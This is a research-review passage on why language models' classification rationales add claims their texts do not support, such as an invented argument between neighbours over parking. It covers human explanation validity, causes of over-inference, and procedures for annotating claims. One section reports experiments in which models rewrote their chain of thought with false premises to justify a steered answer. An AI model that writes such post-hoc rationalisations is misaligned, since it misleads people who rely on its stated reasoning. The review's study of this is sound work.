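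The rationales came from two datasets, ECQA and CoS-E. Sun and colleagues' main result is that 88% of the ECQA rationales gave people useful background, compared with 7% of those in CoS-E. In one of their tests, annotators compared the two datasets' rationales for the same 120 questions, and the figures were 85.8% and 30.0%. The size of the gap depends on the method, and annotators agreed only moderately in that test (kappa 0.43), but ECQA was well ahead with both methods.

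Added knowledge also seems to help models. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) had one model explain the known relation between two sentences, then gave the explanation to a second model that had to predict the relation. They blanked out words that would have given the answer away. On a dataset of entailment problems, three small models in the second role averaged 50% accuracy without an explanation and 61% with a human one. With explanations from the three models, the averages were 64%, 83% and 95%.

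Zaninello and colleagues then scored how strongly each kind of explanation causally connected the two sentences, as a rough measure of whether it added new and relevant knowledge. Across four datasets, the correlation between this score and average accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. They conclude that explanations which add new and relevant information are more likely to help.

But this way of measuring quality would reward over-inference. The first model had the right answer, and its explanation counted as good if the second model could recover that answer. "They have argued about it" would be a strong hint for the label "conflict", even if nobody had argued. When Zaninello and colleagues asked the explaining models to argue against the correct relation, accuracy on the entailment problems fell to 42% with two of the three. (It rose to 60% with the third, partly because its explanations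 often broke off before the opposing argument.) So the second model often followed the explanation even when it led to the wrong answer.

Separating general background from claims about the particular case helps show where reasonable inference ends. The basketball rationale adds a fact about objects with holes, which anyone can check without knowing anything about this ball. The parking rationale adds events in the lives of two households, which only the text or the people involved could confirm. Sun and colleagues' results are a good reason to let a rationale mention that people who move house often bring cars, but not to let it mention an argument, especially since their questions have no source text that a rationale could misreport.

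### Gaps in human explanations

Human explanations are also an unreliable model to copy. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, took samples of 100 human-annotated explanations from each of three datasets. Annotators translated the explanations into formal logic and checked whether the correct answer followed. The average results were:

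| Verdict | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Valid, with every premise needed | 20.4% |
| Valid, but with redundant premises | 21.9% |
| Invalid, missing a plausible premise | 26.0% |
| Invalid, with a logical error | 11.2% |
| Invalid, with no discernible argument | 20.5% |

Nearly 58% of the explanations were invalid, although the two annotators chose the same category for only about 72% of the examples they both checked. Counting missing premises as errors is arguably too strict, since people routinely leave out what they expect others to know. One science explanation omitted the premise that if a change in the environment affects something, the environment affects it. Logical errors, such as confusing "some" with "all", and explanations with no discernible argument are harder to excuse. Together they make up almost a third of the total, so resemblance to human explanations is weak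 evidence that a model's rationale is sound.

However, an argument can be valid without being grounded in the text. In another example, a man leans over a pickup truck, and the explanation for concluding that he is touching it is that leaning over a truck implies touching it. The conclusion follows from that premise, but a person can lean over a truck without touching it. Adding the premise "Neighbours who fill a street with cars are in conflict" would likewise make the parking rationale valid, but the text would support it no better than before.

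### Whether models infer more than people

The evidence on whether models add more than people do is mixed. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini extract stated and implied information from 30 short contexts. The models had to infer as much as possible, then review each inference and discard any that lacked support. People judged the same statements as factual, deducible or wrong.

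For the 15 contexts about social situations, Mistral rejected 22.5% of its own statements, while people rejected 7.0% of them. GPT-4o mini was also significantly stricter than people. For the 15 shorter, more factual contexts, neither model differed significantly from people, largely because people were stricter. They rejected 14.9% of GPT-4o mini's statements about these contexts, compared with 1.5% for the social situations. De Santis and colleagues suggest that short, factual contexts give less support to speculation, which would also apply to two sentences about parked cars. But students judged the social situations and paid online workers judged the factual contexts, so some of the difference may come from who was judging.

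Models also showed signs of caution on the dataset of implied entailments. Five of the six large models that Havaldar and colleagues prompted were less accurate on implied claims than on the dataset as a whole. GPT-4o, for example, labelled 61% of implied claims correctly, compared with 75% overall.

The body-language benchmark in *Mind the Motions* gives the opposite result. Models saw a four-second video clip with up to a minute of dialogue and chose the mental state behind a gesture. For some gestures, the right answer was that they had no particular psychological meaning. Human experts were better on these than on meaningful gestures, and the models were worse:

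| | Meaningful gestures | Gestures without a particular meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 0.0% |

Models read meaning into meaningless gestures far more often than they dismissed meaningful ones, even though most gestures in the test had a meaning. When a person sat forward in one clip, o1 interpreted it as an intention to show empathy.

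These results are compatible because the tasks are so different. De Santis and colleagues gave the models a separate step for finding fault with inferences, with examples of what to discard. The body-language question assumes that a gesture expresses something, which makes "nothing in particular" an awkward answer. *Mind the Motions* also used video, where a model can misperceive the gesture itself. It took the gestures' meanings from a single body-language dictionary, whereas De Santis and colleagues compared models with the majority view of many readers.

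A typical request for a rationale is more like the body-language question. "Explain why this text describes conflict" presupposes that it does, and the model usually has no separate step for withdrawing a claim. Over-interpretation is therefore the more likely error in rationales. This conclusion is inferred from the form of the task, though, and both studies used models much less capable than current ones.

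### Disagreement among people

People only partly agree on where reasonable inference ends, so a codebook has no agreed line to describe. Hota and Jokinen asked 51 people to sort 30 messages to a chatbot by what the sender implicitly wanted: information, guidance, or a response to a feeling. By their definitions, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is an implied request for guidance. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.41). Everyone chose the same class for the clearest message, but the most popular class for the most divisive message got only 43% of the votes. Hota and Jokinen had written the messages to fit the three classes, so agreement on everyday messages would probably be lower.

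Those participants had to pick a class, so they could disagree only about what a message implied. In *Causal Micro-Narratives* (Heddaya, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), annotators could also decide that a sentence made no causal claim. Three annotators read newspaper sentences that mentioned inflation and marked any cause or effect of inflation that each sentence expressed. They rarely disagreed about which cause or effect it was. Most disagreements were about whether the sentence made a causal claim at all, and some annotators consistently found more such claims than others. Agreement on whether there was a claim was 0.67 for recent news and 0.80 for older news, on a measure similar to kappa.

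GPT-4o, prompted with definitions and examples, tended to find causal claims where the annotators saw none. Compared with a small model that Heddaya and colleagues had trained on the annotators' labels, it recognised 47% fewer non-causal sentences in recent news and 60% fewer in older news.

In one sentence, a man complains that unidentified people "have and will cause Inflation to accelerate", destroy jobs, lower family income and increase taxes. Grammatically, those people cause all four harms. Most annotators treated the other three harms as effects of inflation, while the trained model named government spending as the cause of inflation. Heddaya and colleagues call the model's answer a reasonable guess that the sentence doesn't support, and concede that the human reading isn't explicit either. A strict annotator would reject both, but a pragmatic one might well accept the human reading.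 The same set of rationales can therefore have different over-inference rates depending on who annotates them.

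## Why a rationale goes beyond the text

The invented half of the parking rationale has at least five possible explanations, and several may apply at once.

| Explanation | What goes in | What comes out | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label's definition requires a fact | A definition such as "two parties contest a resource" | "The households compete for scarce parking" | Conjecture, with experiments on a related effect |
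| The model argues for a label it already favours | An early leaning towards "conflict" | Claims that make "conflict" look right | Experiments on small models, in other tasks |
| Learned associations outweigh the text | Neighbours, cars and a full street | The usual story about neighbours and parking | Experiments on labels, not on rationales |
| A short text raises the question of why anyone wrote it | Two unremarkable sentences | A grievance that would explain them | Conjecture, with some evidence against it |
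| Longer rationales make more claims | A request for a full explanation | More chances of an unsupported claim | Arithmetic, and experiments on biographies |

Literature searches found no study that tested any of the five on unsupported claims in a text classifier's rationales, so all the evidence comes from related tasks.

### The definition requires a fact

A rationale has to connect the text with what the label means. Suppose a codebook defines conflict as two parties contesting a resource. The argument for the label then has three steps:

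1. A text describes conflict if two parties in it contest a resource.
2. The two households contest a resource.
3. The text therefore describes conflict.

The codebook provides step 1, but nothing in the text provides step 2. A model that has to conclude "conflict" can complete the argument by writing step 2 itself, and "the households compete for scarce parking" restates that step. If this explanation is right, the invented claim should resemble the codebook's definition, so a codebook that defined conflict by hostile remarks should lead the model to invent hostile remarks instead.

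Legal reasoning has the same structure. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI systems, has a category for facts that a model invents while applying a rule to a case. In its example, a model writes that two people divorced by agreement, which the prompt doesn't mention. The category shows that this error is already known, but it doesn't establish that the rule causes the model to invent the fact.

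Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, studied models that reach a verdict when a fact it requires is missing. They built 11,478 pairs of case descriptions covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. The descriptions in each pair are as similar as possible, except that one changes a decisive condition so that the charge no longer holds. Models sometimes predicted that the charge held in both. The study looked only at verdicts, but a model asked to explain such a verdict would have to either skip the missing condition or invent it.

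The closest experiment tested forms rather than definitions. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models questions they didn't have the information to answer, such as how the public reacted to a post that showed 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the replies' text. Only the answer format changed. In prose, GPT-5.5 stated what the reaction was in 2% of trials. When a form had required fields for the reaction and no way to mark them as unknown, it filled them in in all 40 trials. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", it never invented a reaction.

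The form can't be the whole explanation for the nine open-weight models, because all of them invented reactions in at least 65% of their prose answers. They also mostly didn't use the "insufficient evidence" option. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials.

A classifier that must choose between "conflict" and "cooperation" is in much the same position as GPT-5.5 with the required form. But Usman's results are better evidence for invented labels than for invented reasons. In other trials, the form was about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in all 20, for instance concluding that the customer was "frustrated" from a high-priority mark and three earlier contacts. The form also required a customer quote, but GPT-5.5 never made one up and wrote that none was available. The mood field accepted only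 a few fixed values, while the quote field, like a rationale, had room for a disclaimer.

It is plausible that requiring a model to answer leads it to invent claims, but nobody appears to have tested this by changing a label's definition and counting the unsupported claims.

### Arguing for a favoured label

A model may also lean towards a label before it writes any reasons, and then write reasons that fit that label. This is to be expected in predict-then-explain, where the label comes first, but it can also happen in explain-then-predict.

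Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four kinds of two-choice question. They tried to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity just before it began its chain of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored above 0.99 for questions about whether social behaviour is acceptable. The scores were lower, from 0.69 to 0.88, for logic problems, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.

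They then shifted the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often reversed a correct answer, and more often than equally large shifts in random directions did. Sometimes the reasoning changed to match the new answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. After the shift, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the new answer didn't follow from the premises, whether the premises were true or false.

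The experiment by Cox and colleagues is the best causal evidence for any of the five explanations, because false premises appeared when they changed the model's leaning. However, the shift also acted on the words of the answer, so it may have changed some answers directly. It also had little effect on the one reasoning model they tried. Furthermore, "Messi is a basketball player" is false, whereas the text leaves open whether "they have argued about it" is true. Claims like the second are presumably easier to invent, since nothing the model has learned contradicts them.

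Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for signs of one-sidedness in actual text classification. DeepSeek-R1 labelled about 100,000 texts and explained each label. Patil also trained simple classifiers that give every word a weight for or against each label. For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest supporting words and five of the strongest contradicting ones, and measured what share of each group the explanation mentioned. These are the averages with one of the two types of simple classifier:

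| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of companies, films and so on | Correct | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| | Wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News articles | Correct | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| | Wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| | Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct labels mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting words than explanations of wrong labels. Patil interprets this as a sign that explanations follow the evidence in the text and are not purely made up afterwards.

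The same figures are also consistent with a model arguing for its own label. According to the method section, a word counts as supporting or contradicting relative to the *simple classifier's* label. When DeepSeek-R1 is wrong and the simple classifier is right, some "contradicting" words may therefore support DeepSeek-R1's label, and we would expect a model defending that label to mention them. The measure also counts only words that occur in the text, so it can reveal selective quotation but not invented events, such as an argument between neighbours.

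*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a small demonstration of a model inventing a reason. The researchers collected comments that human annotators considered harmless but models flagged as toxic, then told a GPT model to explain why such a comment was toxic. For the comment "Can you read?", it answered that the writer probably intended to belittle or mock someone's intelligence. The model had been told that the comment was toxic, and it added an intention to justify that label. But the researchers had also asked for the likely person and context behind the comment, so they had partly requested the addition.

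### Associations from training

Wang and colleagues found these explanations too generic to be useful, so they used an indirect method to find out what models associate with the harmless comments the models flag. The parking text raises a similar question, because people who write about their neighbours' cars are presumably often complaining. A model that has learned this may describe the usual complaint instead of what the text says.

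The main experiment used comments of fewer than ten words without offensive terms. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B) had to imagine who would most likely make each comment, and in what situation. For each topic, such as politics, the researchers then calculated

gap = similarity(topic, scenario) − similarity(topic, comment).

A positive gap means the model's scenario is closer to the topic than the comment is. The index for a topic is the share of positive gaps minus the share of negative ones. The study compared the index for harmless comments that a model flagged with the index for harmless comments it let through.

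All three models brought debates, conspiracy theories and politics into the scenarios more strongly when they had flagged the comment. Part of this difference comes from how the topics were selected, because the researchers took them from the scenarios for flagged comments. But the researchers also chose eight general topics separately, and the political ones again showed a larger difference than race or gender.

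The scenarios show which context a model tends to add when a text has almost none. The researchers stress that the scenarios are not rationales. They asked the models to imagine a scene, and a moderator that flags a comment doesn't necessarily imagine the same one.

To test whether topics affect the label, the researchers put a short introduction, either neutral or naming a topic, before each of 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with the neutral version, "politics" raised the share of comments flagged by 0.26 to 0.90 percentage points, depending on the model. "Republicans" raised it by 0.16 to 1.16 points and "Democrats" by 0 to 0.38 points. These effects are causal but small. They also don't quite show that associations outweigh the text, because the introduction was part of the text the model received.

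*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan et al., 2024) examined how far earlier training outweighs the examples in a prompt. Six models labeled emotions and moral values in short texts, using prompts that contained example texts with labels and an expert's reasoning. In some prompts, the researchers shuffled the labels and reasoning so that they no longer belonged to the example texts. The larger models' predictions from intact prompts were closer to their predictions from shuffled prompts than to the correct labels.

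Expert raters nevertheless judged 90% to 99% of the models' rationales reasonable when the examples were intact. When the examples were shuffled, they still judged 81% of one OpenAI model's rationales reasonable for morality and 89% for emotions. The raters also noticed that models routinely missed sarcasm while giving sensible reasons for a literal reading.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) qualified this result in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*. Datasets of this kind usually combine the labels of several annotators who disagree, which makes the examples inconsistent. Models tended to do better with one annotator's labels. One annotator chose "authority" more readily than the others when a text mentioned an authority figure, and most of the models learned this tendency from the examples. However, inconsistent labels explained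 only part of the models' poor results.

Together, the two studies suggest that earlier training dominates most when the examples in the prompt are muddled. They are weaker evidence about over-inference, because they compare the influence of training with that of the examples, not that of the text to be classified, and the models are now old.

### The question of why someone wrote it

Listeners usually assume that a speaker has a reason for saying something. If someone mentions that John paid the cashier, which customers normally do, listeners may conclude that John often doesn't pay. Similarly, a reader of the parking text may wonder why anyone would write two such dull sentences, and may assume a quarrel with the neighbours because it would explain them.

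Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, tested whether models share the expectation that people say informative things. In one example, Mary is either boring or surprising, and she digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. Once people have read that Mary is surprising, they process "fork" more easily than "shovel". In the nine models tested, "surprising" raised the probability of "fork", but "shovel" remained more probable.

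Reasoning models showed the reversal when they had to rate how expected the fork was, and in most other types of context. They did not show it when the only cue was that the words came from a conversation, where people presumably say things for a reason.

Liu and colleagues also examined 760 summaries of the models' reasoning about surprising details, using an LLM judge that agreed well with human annotators on a sample (kappa 0.79). Depending on the type of context, 46% to 77% of the summaries included inferences that explained the detail but that the context didn't directly support. One such inference was that a child, or someone with limited resources, might dig with a fork. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be over-inferring compared with people.

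All of those summaries were about something odd, and nothing in the parking text is odd, so they support the explanation less than they seem to. For statements that are too ordinary, the evidence counts against it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models, unlike people, did not react to the redundancy of sentences like the one about John and the cashier. In 56% of the conversation summaries, models also failed to recognise the cue that something newsworthy was coming. A model that misses such cues is unlikely to infer why anyone would write about parked cars.

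The invented television announcement that Mire and colleagues found is not a clear counterexample, because the requirement to summarise even the shortest posts explains it equally well. Asking why someone wrote a text may explain people's misreadings of it better than it explains models' misreadings.

### More claims, more chances to err

The last explanation needs no assumption about how a model interprets the text. If each of *n* claims is unsupported with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a rationale contains at least one unsupported claim is

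1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% in a rationale with six claims and 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72% in one with twelve. The expected over-inference rate is 10% in both cases, but under these assumptions, someone who rejects any rationale with an unsupported claim will reject more of the long ones.

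The claims in a rationale are probably not independent, for two reasons. Claims build on each other, so once a model has written that the households compete for parking, it is probably more likely to add that they have argued about it. Texts also differ in how many claims they can support. Suppose one text in five is so thin that each claim about it has a 40% chance of being unsupported, while the chance is 2.5% for the other texts. The average is still 10%, but the probability of at least one unsupported claim is only 30% for six claims and 41% for twelve, because the unsupported claims are concentrated in fewer rationales.

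A constant *p* is doubtful too. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. A wrong fact made it slightly more likely that the next one was also wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but this effect did not extend past the next fact. When the researchers planted false facts in the opening sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as without them.

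The main reason for the decline seems to be that the model ran out of facts it knew well. When it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, such as their career, it was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than when it divided the 400 words between two parts.

Errors are probably more strongly correlated in rationales than in biographies, because the claims in a rationale form an argument, while facts such as a date of birth and a job are separate. Running out of material may also affect rationales more. The parking text states two facts, so a model that writes six claims about it has used up those facts after the second claim.

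### Separating the definition from the favoured label

The definition and the favoured label can both lead to the same sentence about scarce parking, so it is hard to tell which one caused it. An experiment could separate them by holding the text and label constant, giving the model the parking text and the label "conflict" and requiring it to write the rationale. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses a similar set-up, in which a model is given the answer before it writes the reasoning, and finds that this leads to rationalisation.

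The researchers would then vary the codebook. One version would define conflict by a contested resource, another by hostile remarks, and a third would give only the label's name. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) offers a model for this, since it classifies political texts using nearly identical prompts, including one with only label names and one with full definitions. Separately, the researchers would strengthen the model's leaning towards "conflict" by shifting its internal activity, as Cox and colleagues did. Annotators who didn't know which prompt had produced a rationale would count invented claims about scarcity and about hostile remarks.

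| Change | Prediction if the definition is responsible | Prediction if the favoured label is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Define conflict by hostile remarks, not by a contested resource | Invented remarks replace invented scarcity | The same mix of invented claims |
| Remove the definition | Fewer invented claims | About as many |
| Strengthen the leaning towards "conflict" | No change | More invented claims |

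Both explanations predict that the invented claims would mostly disappear if the label were changed to "neither", so that change alone would not separate them. The experiment would also need a matched text, like those in *PROSE*, that adds one sentence about nine cars and six spaces. That text would support a claim of scarcity, so the comparison would show whether the model responds to the evidence at all.

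The result could well be that the leaning determines whether a model invents claims and the definition determines which claims it invents. If so, rewriting the definition would change the invented claims without making them rarer.

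## How annotators identify unsupported claims

Someone who reads the parking rationale straight through may well accept it, because each claim leads to the next. Unsupported claims are easier to spot when an annotator splits the rationale into separate claims and searches the text for each one. The procedure below combines steps from several annotation studies, none of which used every step.

### A procedure in five steps

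1. Read the text and the codebook, but not the model's label or rationale. Choose a label and mark the words that led to it.
2. Read the rationale and split it into atomic claims.
3. Next to each claim, copy the words in the text that support it, and write down any assumption the claim also needs.
4. Decide whether the text supports each claim. If it doesn't, choose a type of error.
5. Compare the verdicts with those of a second annotator who worked alone. Calculate agreement first, then discuss the differences.

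Annotators should split a rationale into claims carefully, because a single word can add a claim. Suppose the model had written, "The new neighbours deliberately fill the street with their cars, and the households have argued over the scarce parking." The word "deliberately" adds an intention, "their" adds that the cars belong to the neighbours, and "scarce" adds a shortage of parking. An annotator who split the sentence only at "and" could miss all three. All annotators should also judge the same list of claims so that their verdicts are comparable.

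The record for this sentence might look like this:

| Claim | Words in the text | Assumption needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New neighbours arrived | "New people moved in next door" | None | Supported |
| The street is full of cars | "The street is full of cars now" | None | Supported |
| Some of the cars are theirs | "now" | People who move house often bring cars | Supported, as a reasonable implication |
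| They fill the street on purpose | None | They want to keep others out | Over-inference (intent) |
| Parking is scarce | "full of cars" | The houses have no driveways | Over-inference (competition) |
| The households have argued | None | They have met and disagreed | Over-inference (personal interaction) |

An annotator can quote words from the text for the claim about scarce parking, but those words support it only with an assumption that the text gives no reason to make. A quotation alone is therefore not enough to show that the text supports a claim.

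Annotators also need to distinguish over-inference from other faults:

- Contradiction: the text rules the claim out ("The street is empty").
- Over-inference: the text leaves the claim open ("They have argued").
- Misattribution: the text supports the claim, but about someone else ("The writer has just moved in").
- Misdescription: the claim is about the text's wording and is false ("The writer uses insulting words").

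A denial can also be an over-inference. If a text doesn't say whether the households in it have argued, "the households have never argued" is as unsupported as "the households have argued". Annotators take longer to establish over-inference than contradiction, because they have to search the whole text to be sure that nothing in it supports the claim.

### Why the text comes first

A rationale can change how an annotator reads a text. After reading "they have argued about it" in the rationale, an annotator may hear the word "now" in the parking text as a complaint and count it as support. An annotator who first read the text alone and wrote down "neither" can more easily notice that the claim about arguing came from the model.

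Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) used this order in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B facts about a language, related languages and languages spoken nearby, and asked it to predict whether the language has a certain feature of grammar or sound. Five students made their own predictions for 180 cases from the same facts. Only after finishing all 180 did they see the model's predictions and its rationales, which were at most two sentences long. The students' majority predictions scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect, so they had a sound basis for judging the rationales.

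In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) hid model output from annotators for the same reason. Their task, from the language-learning company Duolingo, is to decide what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, for example that the speaker is male, an adult or a vegetarian. They cite earlier research on anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Neither study compared annotators who read the text first with those who read the model's output first, so neither shows how much the order matters.

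Annotators who read without help overlook things. In the *WhoSaidIt* project, annotators originally worked through batches of more than 10,000 sentences. Gao and colleagues later had part of the collection labelled again and found that the original annotators had missed about half of the positive cases for many labels, although they had seldom applied a label wrongly. They probably missed a smaller share in the whole collection, because the relabelled sample favoured sentences on which a model had disagreed with them.

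The model had caught some of the omissions. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which, under the new guidelines, counts as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian, although a waiter could also say it. It therefore makes sense to let annotators revise their first reading after seeing the model's output, provided they keep a record of the original.

Annotators can also write down their reasoning before they give a verdict. In *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), five observers read each of 500 accounts of emotional events. They explained in their own words how the narrator probably saw the event before rating it on 22 scales and choosing emotions. They did not see the narrator's own answers to the same questions. Writing the explanation first was meant to base the ratings on explicit reasoning instead of a quick impression. Copying out the supporting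 words before judging a claim has the same purpose.

### What a single verdict misses

In many studies, annotators give one verdict on the whole rationale. This is quicker than judging each claim, but it doesn't show which claim is unsupported, and a rationale with five supported claims and one invented claim may pass.

In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, a study of models that distinguish machine-written from human-written text, three annotators marked each explanation as accurate or inaccurate and agreed closely (kappa 0.84). GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human-written texts, but the annotators rejected its explanations for 37 of those 78, which checking only the labels would have missed.

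The study then sorted the faulty explanations by cause. Most relied on features that are real but prove little, such as technical vocabulary. The table gives the share that cited features the text did not have:

| Model | When the label was right | When the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.3% | 9.9% |

The table gives each cause as a percentage of the faulty explanations, not of all explanations. The percentages for each model add up to 100%, so each explanation apparently counted under only one cause. An explanation with both a weak criterion and an invented feature may have been counted only under the weak criterion, in which case invented features were more common than the table indicates.

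In one example, a model judged a short passage on gravitational waves to be machine-written, citing its "repetitive sentence structures" and its repeated mention of "gravitational waves" and "breakthrough". The passage has no repetitive structure, and "breakthrough" occurs only once. An annotator can expose this misdescription by counting words, but cannot refute an over-inference such as "they have argued about it" that way. The high agreement in this study may therefore not carry over to over-inference.

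### Contradiction is a different fault

In the second stage of the language study, the students answered yes or no to whether each rationale was consistent with the evidence and the prediction. On average, they found contradictions in 20.9% of the rationales, and their agreement was only 0.42 (kappa).

These two figures make it possible to work out how often the students agreed. If *p* is the share of rationales that annotators flag and κ is kappa, the probability that a second annotator flags a rationale that the first has flagged is

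*p* + κ(1 − *p*) = 0.209 + 0.415 × 0.791 ≈ 0.54.

When one student flagged a rationale, the chance that another student would flag it too was only slightly more than 50%. The same students had a kappa of 0.89 on the predictions themselves, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement about rationales.

Annotators may have disagreed because a single question covered several faults. Wang and colleagues examined the 30 rationales that at least three of the five students had flagged, and the model's predictions were correct in 26 of these cases. Eight of the rationales consisted of the phrase "Insufficient direct evidence". For the language Shan, most of the evidence pointed to "no", yet the model answered "yes" and offered only that phrase. Another rationale left out evidence for the opposite answer, and a third mentioned features of the language that the prompt hadn't supplied.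 Annotators could reasonably differ over whether an omission or an empty phrase is a contradiction.

Wang and colleagues compared the 30 flagged rationales with 30 that no student had flagged, and found no outside fact about a language in any of them. The model misreported or ignored its evidence but did not add to it, so the 20.9% figure does not measure over-inference. The parking rationale adds a claim without contradicting its evidence, so annotators who were asked only about contradictions would not flag it.

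### Why fluent additions escape notice

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied what people reward when they choose the better of two answers. They used maths and logic questions from two public collections of human preferences. Three language models and three of the researchers scored the answers on twelve qualities, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the scores. The four sets of scores and two collections produced eight lists of the five most influential qualities.

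Correctness was on all eight lists, completeness on seven and plausibility on five. None included hallucination, which Li and colleagues define as introducing information that the source doesn't contain. They define plausibility as a rationale seeming believable "regardless of truth".

Over-inference makes a rationale more complete and plausible. The invented argument connects the full street to the label "conflict", so a rater who values complete explanations may prefer the rationale that contains it.

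This extrapolates from a different task. A maths question has little source text to go beyond, and an invented number usually makes the answer wrong, so the correctness score may already have captured much of the effect of hallucination. Li and colleagues also averaged the three researchers' scores without measuring how well the researchers agreed.

Readers may also miss an addition because they have made the same guess themselves. In Sun and colleagues' *CAREBench*, observers tended to rate events as more urgent than the narrators did. They chose most emotions less often than the narrators, but "lonely", "panicked", "guilty" and "confused" were relatively more prominent in their answers. If a rationale stated that a narrator had panicked, an observer who had assumed the same might not notice that the account never mentioned it. *CAREBench* was not designed to test this, but the risk is a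 good reason to make annotators find the supporting words even for claims that seem obvious.

### Coding sentence by sentence

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* comes closer to judging claims one at a time. Eighty adolescents aged 12 to 18 donated about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and filled in questionnaires on eight topics, including support from friends, discrimination and sleep. Ten open-weight models then predicted their answers to each questionnaire from the previous 30 days of messages.

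The models could distinguish between participants only on topics that appear directly in messages: bad experiences with peers, discrimination, and conversations about mental health. With the best method, correlations between predicted and reported scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.38 for these topics and from −0.23 to 0.05 for the other five, which depended more on how participants felt about their experiences.

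To see where the predictions went wrong, the researchers analysed 204 chains-of-thought, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. Each sentence received a primary code for its main function, such as quoting evidence, interpreting it or calculating a score, and could receive a secondary code for an additional function. Two secondary codes, I-BEHAV and I-MIND, mark inferences that go beyond what the evidence directly establishes. I-BEHAV covers the participant's behaviour, and I-MIND covers the participant's feelings, judgements or likely answers.

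For example, a sentence that lists messages sent after midnight only reports evidence. Annotators label a sentence I-BEHAV if it infers a habit of messaging late at night, and I-MIND if it infers distress about sleep.

Whether the inference in an I-MIND sentence was justified depended on the messages and the questionnaire item. Many items asked how participants felt, so a model could hardly answer them without inferring feelings. I-MIND was also almost as common in the more accurate half of the predictions (2.35% of secondary codes) as in the less accurate half (2.93%).

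I-MIND inferences made up only 0.72% of all codes, but a single one about a feeling can still decide the score. The chains-of-thought were also long (about 166 sentences each in the 40 that two people coded), and nearly two fifths of the codes were for checking or restating earlier steps.

Three of the inaccurate predictions show how this happened:

| What the model found | Predicted score | Participant's own score |
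|---|---|---|
| Friends replied supportively and offered help | 3.8 out of 4 for support | 0 |
| Supportive exchanges, many of which it discounted | 0 out of 4 for support | 3.2 |
| No message that linked anxiety or withdrawal to social media | 0 out of 4 for problematic use | 3.33 |

The first model treated an offer of help as proof that the participant felt supported. The third treated silence as a "no", a kind of unsupported denial annotators can easily overlook. The prompt allowed all three models to answer that the evidence was insufficient.

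Misattribution was another common problem. Some of the less accurate chains-of-thought counted any insult about someone's identity as discrimination against the participant. A more accurate one left out a remark about sexuality because it was about another person. Annotators of rationales should likewise check who did what to whom, since a claim can match the words of a text but be about the wrong person.

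To protect the adolescents' privacy, the study's researchers never read the messages. A language model replaced each quotation with a short description, such as "self-harm mention", and the annotators saw only these descriptions. They could recognise when a feeling had been inferred from a message, but they couldn't check whether the model had interpreted the message correctly. I-MIND also covers only the participant's own mind, so it would not apply to claims about other people's motives, such as why someone's neighbours park where they do.

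Separating the two decisions is still useful for rationales. An annotator can first mark every claim about a person's mind, then decide whether the text supports it. The annotator would mark both "The writer is annoyed" and "they take the spaces on purpose", then check each against the text.

### Written rules for relations and intent

Annotators who worked on text classification in the *WhoSaidIt* project reported two recurring faults in the models' output. The models relied on single words, for example labelling the speaker a parent because a sentence about other people contained "mom". They also inferred relations or intent that the text didn't support, which Gao and colleagues call "context hallucination". This second fault closely matches over-inference. Gao and colleagues give no count or example of it, so their report is evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how often.

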